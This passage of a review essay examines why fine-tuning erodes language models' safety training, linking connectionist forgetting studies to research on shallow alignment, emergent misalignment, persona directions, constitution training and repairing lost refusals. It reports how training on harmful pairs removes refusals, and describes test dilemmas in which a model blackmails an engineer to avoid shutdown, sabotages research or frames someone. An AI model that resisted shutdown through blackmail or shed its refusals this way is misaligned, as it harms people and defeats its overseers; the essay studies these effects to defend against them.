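Such a narrow change is easy to overwrite, because even training on an unrelated subject affects how the model begins a reply. Training on answers that start with "1." moves the opening especially far from "I'm sorry". Consistent with this, He and colleagues found that gradients from the first few tokens of a response were the most informative for ranking examples.

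A more direct test is to protect the opening of a response during training and see whether refusals survive. Qi, Panda and colleagues changed the training objective to constrain shifts in the model's predictions much more strongly for the first five tokens than for later ones. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on dialogue summaries, the attack success rate was 23.4 percent without the constraint and 3.2 percent with it. The quality score for its summaries was 51.7 without the constraint and 50.1 with it. On a task that involved writing database queries, the constraint reduced the attack success rate from 15.4 to 3.2 percent with almost no loss in task performance. It was less useful for maths training, where it lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 41.7 to 37.4 percent and there had been little damage to prevent.

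It is less certain how far this account applies to current systems, because the detailed measurements come from models released by early 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow alignment as a known property of current models, but cites the 2024 work for it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at later points in a harmful response and examined the model's internal state there. That state separated harmful content from harmless more clearly the further the response had gone. A model may therefore detect that its response is harmful and still continue it, in which case the shallowness lies in the link between detection and refusal.

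### Data that oppose the old behaviour

Training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers teaches a model to do what its alignment training taught it not to do. None of the datasets discussed so far did this, and their effect was far weaker. In the 2023 experiments, a small set of such pairs raised the share of replies with the worst harmfulness score to 91.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0 percent for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on the whole Alpaca dataset raised it to only 31.8 and 16.1 percent, respectively.

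*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two problems. Training on a customer's harmless data risks making the model forget what it learned before, and data that include harmful examples also contradict that earlier learning. McCloskey and Cohen's two tasks differed in a similar way, since the two sets of sums were compatible but the word lists required different answers to the same syllable.

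The difference affects what a safeguard can achieve. With harmless fine-tuning, some weights may satisfy both the old training and the new. The Llama-2 model that learned to summarize dialogues and still refused harmful requests shows this is possible for at least that task. If the new data directly contradicts the old, a model can't fit both unless it learns a cue for when each applies. Without such a cue, the provider has to reject the new examples or let one set of data override the other.

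Training to correct over-refusal falls between these cases. Aligned models wrongly refuse some harmless requests, and training that corrects this has harmless content but teaches the model to answer where it used to refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that this reversal can spread to harmful requests that never appear in the training data, and that the effect is larger when the model was originally more inclined to refuse. The spread was small when the training requests shared a superficial feature, probably because the model could learn an exception for that feature and keep its general tendency to refuse. An update meant to reduce over-refusal therefore needs to be tested on harmful requests too, even if every training example is harmless.

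### Learning from a model's own outputs

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers supplied by someone else, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with maths, science questions and software tool use as the new tasks. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested each on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar performance on the new task, but the benchmark scores fell, most steeply after maths training.

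The quantity that best predicted the loss was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old model and the new one. For a given prompt, it is

KL(old ‖ new) = Σ P_old(y) × ln[P_old(y) / P_new(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and large if the new model has nearly abandoned responses that the old one often gave. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged it over prompts from the new task, so a developer can compute it without any of the old training data.

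An invented example shows why the training method affects this number. Suppose a question has two correct answers. The old model gives the first with probability 0.4, the second with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers might raise them to 0.784 and 0.196, keeping their four-to-one ratio. Supervised training on a dataset that always uses the second answer might produce 0.01 and 0.97, nearly eliminating the first answer even though it is correct. Both new models are right 98 percent of the time, but the KL divergence is about 1.3 for the reinforcement learning model and 2.9 for the supervised one.

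In a small image-recognition network, the KL divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. The total size of the weight changes accounted for only 34 percent, and shifts in the network's internal activity accounted for 52 to 55 percent. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71 percent, which is still a strong relationship, but other causes may also contribute.

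How much a model forgets seems to depend more on the source of the answers it is trained on than on the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. A model trained only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, retained old skills about as well as with full reinforcement learning. A method that used both good and bad answers from outside sources did about as badly as supervised fine-tuning. In the image network, supervised training even forgot less than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the labels that gave the smallest possible KL divergence. The advantage of training on a model's own answers is consistent with the delta rule, in which a small error produces a small weight change, because the model already assigns them fairly high probability.

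There is some reason to expect the same for alignment, since training a model on its own answers is less likely to change how it opens a reply. But the benchmarks in *RL's Razor* measured abilities, not refusal of harmful requests. Reinforcement learning also keeps a model close to its earlier version only as far as the reward allows. If the reward favours compliance or flattery, training will move the model towards them, as OpenAI's experience with user ratings in GPT-4o suggests.

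*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning alone still drifted from their starting point and could also lose the ability to learn new tasks. After a round on maths, a model's accuracy on a new fact-checking task fell to almost zero within 40 steps and stayed there. After a round on physics, it could still learn the task and reached 19.9 percent. Retention tests after a single round would not detect this loss of plasticity.

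### Learning rate, duration, adapters and size

Training settings can matter as much as the choice of dataset. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K raised its attack success rate only from 1.5 to 3.3 percent. He and colleagues measured a rate of 41.0 percent after fine-tuning the same model on just 100 random GSM8K problems, using five passes and small batches. The two teams used different harmful requests and graders, but the settings probably explain part of the gap. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues had found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made fine-tuning on Alpaca more damaging.

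Longer training has a less regular effect. More passes through Alpaca did not always produce more harmful replies, probably because the models overfitted and became worse at answering any request, including harmful ones. In the run on Qwen3-8B, by contrast, safety collapsed late. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that most of the weights' movement along the danger direction came early, while the safety rating fell only from 5 to 4. The rating then fell below 1, even though the movement had slowed. If this pattern is common, a model can pass its safety tests after one update but be so close to failing them that a modest second update causes most of the visible loss of safety.

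*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the loss of alignment to accelerate. Even if the first steps of fine-tuning avoid the weights on which alignment depends, the curvature of the loss landscape can cause later steps to change them. The paper predicts that the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time would multiply the loss by sixteen. The Qwen3-8B run fits this account only in part, because its weights moved in the danger direction from the start.

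Low-rank adapters offer less protection than their small size suggests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used adapters of rank 16, and attack success rates still rose. In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on random sequences and then taught it a procedure for searching graphs. The network kept 28 percent of the sequences when they retrained only its feed-forward layers, which store much of what a network has memorized, and 26 percent when they used an adapter of rank 97 on the same layers. The low-rank restriction gave no benefit here, though they did not test a range of ranks.

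The choice of weights to train made a larger difference. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to predict the results of running code. Changing only the weights that determine which earlier words the model attends to preserved 67.2 percent of its ability to answer factual questions. Changing only the feed-forward layers preserved 6.8 percent, and full fine-tuning preserved 4.6 percent, with no better performance on the new task. These experiments did not test whether refusals depend on the same weights as factual knowledge.

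Larger models are not clearly safer. Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger networks are generally more resistant to forgetting. But when He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on random Alpaca examples, the attack success rate was 28.8 percent for the 13-billion-weight version and 13.0 percent for the 7-billion-weight version. With the examples they had selected by internal patterns, the rates were almost equal, at 71.8 and 71.0 percent. Both models are much smaller than today's leading systems, for which public evidence of this kind is scarce.

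## How new learning fits into or distorts existing knowledge

Most of what people know is better organized than McCloskey and Cohen's arbitrary word lists. Someone who hears that an unfamiliar animal is a bird can guess that it has feathers and lays eggs. A language model's knowledge is organized in a similar way, including its knowledge of how honest, careless and malicious people behave. How much a new lesson damages existing knowledge depends partly on whether it fits that organization.

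### A network that learned about living things

In 1990 David Rumelhart built a small network that developed organized knowledge from separate facts. Its input is the name of a living thing and one of four relations: *isa* ("is a"), *is*, *can* or *has*. It learns to switch on every output that correctly completes the statement. For "robin can", these are *grow*, *move* and *fly*. The network learns about two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. Each name has its own input unit, so the input for "robin" is no more similar to the input for "canary" than to the input for "oak".

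The name units feed a layer of eight representation units, whose pattern of activity becomes the network's internal description of each thing. Nobody specifies these patterns in advance. When McClelland and colleagues repeated the simulation in 1995, they used interleaved learning, sweeping through all the facts 500 times and changing the weights slightly after each fact. After 25 sweeps the patterns were still in no sensible order, with oak's closer to canary's than to pine's. By 200 sweeps the network had separated plants from animals, and by 500 it had also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. Robins and canaries ended up with similar patterns because most of the correct answers about them are the same.

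This organization lets the network go beyond its training. McClelland and colleagues describe adding a sparrow and teaching the network only what kind of thing it is, mixed in with the old facts. The network gave the sparrow a pattern like those of the robin and canary, and then correctly completed "sparrow can" and "sparrow has" for properties the two birds share. Where they differ, such as in whether they sing, it produced a compromise.

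### The penguin

A penguin is harder to place because it is a bird that swims and cannot fly. McClelland and colleagues taught the trained network about penguins in two ways, at the same learning rate. In focused learning, they trained it repeatedly on the new facts alone. In interleaved learning, they added the new facts to the full set and continued training on everything.

With focused learning, the network learned about penguins much faster, but it began treating all animals, and to a lesser extent all plants, as things that swim and do not fly. Its answers about other birds became much worse on the points where they differ from penguins. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since a penguin can do everything the fish can. An average over all the animals would have understated the harm to the birds. The damage was still milder than with McCloskey and Cohen's word lists.

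Interleaved learning was slower, both because the penguin shared each sweep with everything else and because each presentation of it taught the network less. But the network's other knowledge stayed almost intact. Continued training on the old facts corrected any change that led the network to treat robins as swimmers, so the network gradually adjusted its patterns for similar animals until it could represent a bird that swims.

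### Rats with a map

An experiment with rats suggests that fast learning does not always damage existing knowledge. McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020), in *Integration of new information in memory*, describe how Tse and colleagues trained rats in 2007 to find food in a two-by-three-metre arena. Each of six flavours indicated a different place to dig. The rats took several weeks to learn the six pairs. They then had a single session with two new flavours, whose food lay right next to places they already knew.

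Within two days, the researchers removed the hippocampus, a brain structure needed for forming new memories, from half of the rats. These rats later remembered the two new pairs as well as the intact rats did, and still remembered the original six. Other parts of the brain must therefore have absorbed the new pairs within two days. In a second arena with an unfamiliar layout, the intact rats learned as slowly as they had at the start, and those without a hippocampus made no progress.

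Tse and colleagues concluded that the rats had acquired a schema, a learned structure in which each item has a definite place, and could fit new pairs into it. McClelland and colleagues point out that the new food lay beside familiar places, so a rat could have succeeded by linking the new flavour to a place it already knew. The experiment therefore does not show that rats can add a truly new location just as quickly.

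Pretraining can give a network a similar advantage. In 1993 McRae and Hetherington used it to reduce interference in tasks like McCloskey and Cohen's. In 2013 McClelland tested the effect of a schema directly, using Rumelhart's network. He taught it two facts about a trout (a typical fish), a cardinal (a typical bird) or a penguin, without interleaving. The network learned the trout and the cardinal very quickly, with only slight interference. It could also infer properties it had not been taught, such as fish-like ones for the trout. The penguin took longer to learn and interfered far more with existing knowledge.

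Both facts about the trout push the weights from its input unit towards a fish-like pattern. The later weights already turn such a pattern into the right answers, so the error disappears before those weights change much. The two facts about the penguin push its weights in different directions, one towards the birds and one towards the fish. The network settles on a pattern in between, and must then alter the later weights, which it also uses for the other animals.

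### What a linear network learns quickly

Most new things are less typical than McClelland's trout but fit existing knowledge better than his penguin. To study these intermediate cases, McClelland and colleagues analysed a simpler network in 2020. It has an input unit for each of eight living things, one hidden layer, and an output unit for each property. Every unit only adds up its weighted inputs.

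The facts form a table with a row for each living thing and a column for each property, containing 1 where the thing has the property and 0 where it does not. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of simpler ones:

table = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is called a dimension. Its vector u gives the living things it applies to, its vector v gives the properties that go with it, and the number s is its strength. Here the strongest dimension describes the average animal, and the second strongest describes the average plant. One of the others separates birds from fish, another separates trees from flowers, and four weaker ones distinguish the members of each pair, such as the sparrow and the hawk.

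The network learns a dimension quickly if it already has part of it. Consider one path from an input unit through a hidden unit to an output unit, with weight w₁ before the hidden unit and w₂ after it. When the input is 1, backpropagation changes the weights by

Δw₁ = ε × error × w₂  and  Δw₂ = ε × error × w₁

Suppose the network has already learned the dimension, so w₂ is 1, but the item is new, so w₁ is 0. With ε at 0.1 and an error of 1, the first step raises w₁ by 0.1 and leaves w₂ unchanged. Only the new item uses w₁, so this step cannot worsen the output for any other item. If the dimension is also new, both weights start close to zero. If each is 0.01, the first step raises them by only about 0.001.

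When all items are interleaved, the strength a of a dimension grows over time t as

a(t) = s × E / (E + s/a(0) − 1), where E = e^(2st/τ)

Here a(0) is the starting strength, s is now the final strength, and τ sets the time scale. A dimension with a final strength of 2 that starts at 1.8, because the network has nearly learned it, reaches 1.98 after 0.6τ. If it starts at 0.001 instead, it takes about 3.05τ, roughly five times as long.

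McClelland and colleagues then added a sparrowhawk, which has all the properties that birds share, is small like the sparrow and fierce like the hawk, and has one unique property. With focused learning, the squared error on the sparrowhawk fell from 9 to about 2.5 after a handful of presentations. At that point, the network's output matched an average bird, with small, large, fierce and meek each half active. Those four errors account for 1 of the remaining 2.5. The sparrowhawk's missing unique property adds another 1, and the unique properties of the sparrow and the hawk, each wrongly half active, add the last 0.5.

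The network could get this far even when the researchers froze the weights after the hidden layer, and in that case its existing knowledge did not change. Removing the rest of the error required changing those weights. This severely damaged what the network had learned about the sparrow and the hawk, and did less damage to what it had learned about the fish. Its knowledge of the plants was unaffected because they share no properties with a sparrowhawk.

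The network needed a new dimension to store all three birds correctly, and it acquired this dimension through interleaved learning. Most of the error on the sparrowhawk again disappeared early, but the new dimension took as long to learn as it would have for a network with no existing knowledge.

The analysis covers only linear networks with two layers of weights, and McClelland and colleagues warn against extending it too confidently to larger, nonlinear ones. It explains why part of a lesson can be easy to learn while another part damages existing knowledge. It also implies that a developer could stop focused training early and keep the easy part, though the network would then have learned the new item only roughly.

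### Lessons that fit a model's values

Suppose a developer wants an aligned model to refuse requests about a newly discovered poison. The model already represents poisons as dangerous and declines to help people use them. Like learning about the trout, this update only has to fit a new item into an existing category, so a small amount of training should be enough.

Suppose a bank trains an honest model on thousands of conversations in which it plays down the fees on one particular account. This case is closer to the penguin, because the model must remain candid in general but be dishonest about one subject. With focused learning, the dishonesty should spread first to other accounts and financial products, and much less to distant tasks such as translation. Mixing in candid answers about the other products should help the model confine the exception, though learning would be slower.

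A lesson that fits existing knowledge can still be unsafe. Pretraining text contains many swindlers, so a base model probably represents their behaviour about as well as it represents honest advice. If the bank's conversations push the model towards talking like a swindler, the weights that produce the rest of a swindler's behaviour are already in place, and the model could quickly pick up much more dishonesty than the conversations contain.

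### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this effect from the loss of refusals, which affects a model's behavior on a much narrower range of prompts. Researchers have found emergent misalignment in models of different families and sizes, and even when fine-tuning used rank-1 adapters.

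In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Its score on a separate honesty test fell less, from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Such figures need some caution, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that rates shift substantially when a different judge grades the same answers. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

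The penguin example is a reasonable model for part of this. In both cases, focused training on a narrow subject alters answers elsewhere, some much more than others. The overlap account predicts that the worst-affected questions will be those the model represents similarly to the training examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this. A model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The more the activity on a test question overlapped with the activity on the training prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them.

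The linear analysis also suggests why misalignment should spread instead of staying confined to one task. A general change can use dimensions the model already has, but a confined one requires a new dimension that separates the task from everything else. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the task-specific kind. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

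But the penguin example is a poor guide to what spreads, because the other animals in Rumelhart's network took on the same properties that the penguin facts had taught, swimming and not flying. A model trained on insecure code writes careless code in new places, but it also shows kinds of misconduct that were not in its training data. This is closer to the trout example, in which the network learned two facts about a new fish and inferred the remaining fish-like properties from its existing knowledge.

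One of Betley and colleagues' controls supports this reading. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how they trained on the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, although the text was almost identical. Overlap between the texts cannot explain the difference, but the implied intention behind the code can, since a teacher who shows students a flaw is a different sort of character from a programmer who hides one in a customer's software.

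The same paper offers stronger evidence for the "persona", or character, explanation. Its experiments identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training data. These directions were present before any fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned made it misaligned in up to 45.4 percent of answers at the highest dose. These interventions are better evidence of causation than the correlations that Zhang and colleagues found.

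Removing the same directions from the weight updates, but not from the activity, had no effect. This casts doubt on any safeguard that only restricts the direction in which fine-tuning can move the weights, because the model may still be able to reach the harmful persona by another route.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects that persona explanations depend on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It instead considers whether the spread is surprising at all, given how similar the base model's representations of the training and test material already are. The two approaches are partly compatible, because a persona present before fine-tuning is a known dimension in the sense of the linear analysis, and training examples that lie on it should strengthen it quickly. The persona account better explains why intention matters and why new kinds of misconduct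 appear, while representation similarity may better explain which questions are affected. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published in November 2026, still describes the cause as contested.

In the persona experiments, broad misalignment increased when a fixed amount of bad data was spread over more subjects. This matters to anyone who screens customers' data, because a reviewer might expect everything else in the data to dilute a few bad examples in each of several subjects. In the linear network, whatever many items have in common forms a strong dimension, and the network learns strong dimensions fastest. Bad medical, financial and legal advice have little in common apart from being bad, so mixing them may teach that common element more effectively.

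### Teaching reasons along with rules

If training on a few narrow lessons can worsen a model's character in general, perhaps it can also improve it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to use this effect to stop Claude from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and averaged the results of three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

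| Training data | Size (million tokens) | Misaligned responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | about 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3 |
| The same with more examples | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The model improved little when trained on thousands of examples of an assistant behaving well in situations very similar to the tests, but much more when the answers also explained why. In the advice dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. This dataset resembled the tests least, yet it worked as well as one 28 times larger. The dataset's quality depended heavily on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that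 step, the rate of misaligned responses was 19 percent.

The advice dataset also did better on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A schema could plausibly explain this, because an isolated example teaches one correct action, while an explanation connects the action to considerations that also apply elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues suggest something similar, but acknowledge that they do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

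They also trained base models on documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The best mixture lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The models learned the constitution's content better from the documents, which resembled pretraining text, than from conversations covering the same material. Part of the aim was to give the model such a clear picture of Claude's character that later training on a few of its traits would bring out the rest, a useful form of the inference in the trout example.

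This kind of generalization has limits. In an experiment on sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to misbehave when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had evidently learned about a character without fully adopting it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's alignment training as a whole often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

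### Whether principles outlast later training

A lesson generalizes widely if it affects situations outside its training data, and it is durable if its effects remain after the model has learned something else. A model could apply a principle everywhere when its training ends and lose it everywhere after the next update, while a narrow rule about one poison might survive dozens of updates because none of them changes the weights it depends on.

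Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effects of constitution training last, but under favourable conditions. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution, and gave each the same reinforcement learning. The advantage of the constitution training persisted, and the two kinds of training together produced a better model than either would have alone. But the reinforcement learning tasks they chose rewarded harmlessness, so the new gradients mostly agreed with the old ones. The result shows that later alignment training does not erase the earlier kind, but a customer's fine-tuning might reward something quite different.

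Connectionist theory does not give connected principles a clear advantage here. In their favour, a model that has understood a principle will already handle many new examples correctly, so training on them should change it little. It may also be able to fit unfamiliar harmless data using what it already knows, as the network did with the trout, without changing the weights its values depend on.

The argument against connected values is that damage can spread through the connections, as when learning about the penguin damaged the network's knowledge of robins and canaries. If honesty about medicine, money and code all depend on the same dimension, then training that lowers that dimension in one area should weaken honesty in all three. Emergent misalignment looks like an example of this. Connected values may therefore hold up better against unrelated or compatible updates but fail more widely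 when an update contradicts the principle they share.

Timing could also matter. Kutasov and colleagues added their documents in a separate stage after pretraining. A developer could instead scatter such material throughout pretraining, so that the model learns about its intended character while it is learning about people, machines, and right and wrong. Interleaving let Rumelhart's network gradually adjust its other knowledge to fit the penguin, and it might likewise let a model adjust its other knowledge to fit its values. But later updates could still change what the model learned in pretraining.

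To test this directly, researchers could teach the same values to two copies of one model, using separate examples for the first and principles for the second, until both behaved equally well. They would then give both copies the same series of updates, some harmless and some in conflict with those values. After each update, they would need to measure behaviour in both familiar and unfamiliar situations. Otherwise they might mistake a model that started out with broader values for one that was better at keeping them.

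## Whether overwritten training is erased or still recoverable

When an updated model stops refusing harmful requests, the failures alone do not show whether the update erased the earlier training or only stopped it from affecting the output. The second kind of loss should be much easier to repair. Psychologists had a way to distinguish them a century before backpropagation became popular.

### Measuring what a recall test misses

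In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory*, described experiments in which he memorized lists of nonsense syllables, let time pass, and then learned the same lists again. Even when he could not recite a list, he often relearned it faster than he had first learned it. The time saved was evidence that a trace remained:

savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

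Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, prove that this ratio does not depend on how strongly a person first learned the material or how long that took.

The invented numbers below describe three networks that learned a list in 200 passes and then learned something else.

| Network | Recall of the old list (%) | Passes to relearn it | Savings (%) |
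|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 75 |
| B | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 240 | −20 |

A recall test does not distinguish these networks. Network A has kept most of what it needs, B has to start again, and C must first reverse changes from the later training that interfere with relearning. Practice of any kind can also speed up learning, so careful experimenters compare relearning time with the time needed to learn a new list of the same kind. If network A needs 50 passes to relearn the old list and would need 120 to learn a new one, its savings are (120 − 50) / 120, or 58 percent.

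Hetherington and Seidenberg brought this measure to connectionist networks in 1989 by timing how long a network took to relearn its original material. A network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. Every speaker at the 1993 workshop that French summarized used the measure. Later work found that some forgetting occurs without this rapid relearning.

A path with one hidden unit and two weights shows where savings in retraining can come from. Suppose the weight before the hidden unit, w₁, and the weight after it, w₂, have both reached 1, so an input of 1 gives the correct output of 1. Later training then cuts w₂ to 0 but leaves w₁ at 1. The output is now 0, as if the network had learned nothing. But retraining with a learning rate of 0.1 brings it above 0.9 in 15 steps, because w₁ is still 1 and this makes the gradient for w₂ large. A path that starts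 with both weights at 0.01 needs about 60 steps. The savings are therefore about 75 percent, but there would be none if the later training had reduced both weights to 0.01.

### Rats that learned two waiting times

In the 1990s, André Ferrara at the University of Liège tested whether animals show savings. Rats could press a lever for food that became available a fixed time after each trial began. Trained rats press fastest around when they expect the food, so the time of peak pressing shows how long they have learned to wait.

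Some rats learned to wait 40 seconds, then 8 seconds, and then 40 again. The switch back to 40 took them as long as the switch to 8 had, which suggests that learning the second interval erased the first. Other rats learned both intervals together, with food arriving sometimes after 8 seconds and sometimes after 40. They then trained on 40 seconds alone until their responses peaked only at that time. When the interval changed to 8 seconds, and later back to 40, they adjusted quickly both times.

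Before the switch to 8 seconds, a rat from either group would have behaved as if it knew only the 40-second interval, but the groups differed in how they had learned. The measure is rough because it compares the return to 40 seconds with the switch to 8, not with the first learning of 40. Still, a network trained by backpropagation would probably behave similarly, because joint training pushes it to represent both answers at once.

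For a language model, this predicts that refusals will be easier to recover after an update if the developer mixed safety training with other training early on, instead of adding it as a separate last stage. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model to the same refusal rate, one in each way, then giving both the same damaging update and counting the examples each needs to recover. But the rats switched quickly in both directions, so a model that has learned both to refuse and to comply may be easy to push toward either behavior.

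### Hidden knowledge in language models

The best-known evidence for savings in language models comes from Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

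Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on questions about half of the original material and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the untouched half returned to nearly 100 percent when they retrained the model after the first 150 steps of the second task, and to 96 percent when they did so at the end of that task. The model could not have worked out one invented person's birthday from another's, so the facts must have survived. This makes the result stronger evidence than fast relearning. Zheng and colleagues call such losses spurious forgetting and attribute them to a decline in "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task.

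Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how old knowledge can become hidden. If all the new facts have answers of one kind, the first training steps push the model towards that kind of answer, whatever the question. Suppose the model scores the correct old answer at 3, other old answers at 1 or less, and the new answers at 0. If training adds 4 to the score of every new answer, they all outrank the correct old answer, but it still ranks first among the old ones. Subtracting the 4 puts it back in first place. When the researchers subtracted this kind of shift in a small model trained on invented biographies, the collapse in recall of old facts disappeared. Only a slow decline remained, caused by changes specific to each fact.

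In some of their experiments, the old facts returned without any retraining on them. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the general push towards their class of answers became a hindrance, and further training on the new facts reversed it. This happened in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, when the new facts were random pairings of invented people with real companies and cities. It did not happen with real products and their manufacturers, where the kind of product gives a clue to the answer and a general push remains useful. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in that case too.

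Fine-tuning on helpful answers probably resembles the case of the products. Nearly every example rewards starting to comply, so a general push towards compliance stays useful throughout training, and nothing in the data would reverse it. Refusals could therefore stay hidden indefinitely without being erased.

Studies of other kinds of forgetting also suggest that overwritten training is not fully erased. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that training models to suppress sensitive knowledge caused almost no change in the first two thirds of their layers. *Lost but not erased* (2026) found that speech models that had switched from one language to another relearned the first faster than other models learned it for the first time. Replacing their earliest layers with those of a model never trained on the first language removed most of the advantage.

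### When the trace disappears

Fine-tuning can eventually erase even knowledge that a model has already stopped showing in its output. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language with six ways of expanding each symbol at every level of its grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models soon stopped producing the other three, but they took orders of magnitude longer to lose the ability to interpret those three in a text and use them to predict what came next.

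The learning rate, ε, affects the loss of a behaviour differently from the slower loss of its underlying representation. The behaviour disappears because the new data push the output consistently in one direction, which moves the weights about ε × t in t steps. The model loses the representation through random differences between batches of data, which partly cancel and move the weights only about ε × √t. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time before the behaviour disappears but quadruples the time before the model loses the representation. The experiments matched both predictions.

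Luo and colleagues also ran a savings test by retraining one model on the full grammar from different points in its fine-tuning. When retraining began while the representations were still intact, the model relearned the upper three of the four levels much faster than a new network learned them. After the longest fine-tuning, it still relearned the top level faster than a new network, but it relearned the others more slowly, like network C in the table.

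They found a similar sequence in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French in well under 100 steps. Retraining that began before the internal representations started to degrade brought French back at once, but later retraining was much less effective.

In a model that goes through many updates, the random changes from each update should also accumulate, so a repair that works after the first update may fail after the tenth, even if both updates reduce refusals by the same amount. Those experiments, however, used one long round of fine-tuning and removed options from the data without teaching the model anything that contradicted them.

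### How many examples bring refusals back

Several studies have tested how much data it takes to restore lost refusals. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant, which made it comply with every harmful request in the test. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with the original model's refusals, and it again refused about 99 percent of the test requests.

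*When Safety Routing Breaks* gave Llama-3.1-8B extra refusal training and then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tried to repair them with one refusal that an algorithm picked from 256 candidates. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Study | Model | Before | After the update | After repair | Refusals used |
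|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 | 100 | about 1 | 10 |
| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 85.7 | 0 | 10 |
| *Safety at One Shot* | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 | 1 |
| *Safety at One Shot* | Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 | 1 |
| *Safety at One Shot* | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 | 1 |

More fine-tuning made repair harder, but it still took few examples. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples instead of 100, the models in *When Safety Routing Breaks* needed 50 refusals to recover. Repair also seems to work on a larger commercial model. After GPT-4.1 had trained on database queries, Zhang and colleagues brought its attack success rate back from 12.4 percent to zero with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted.

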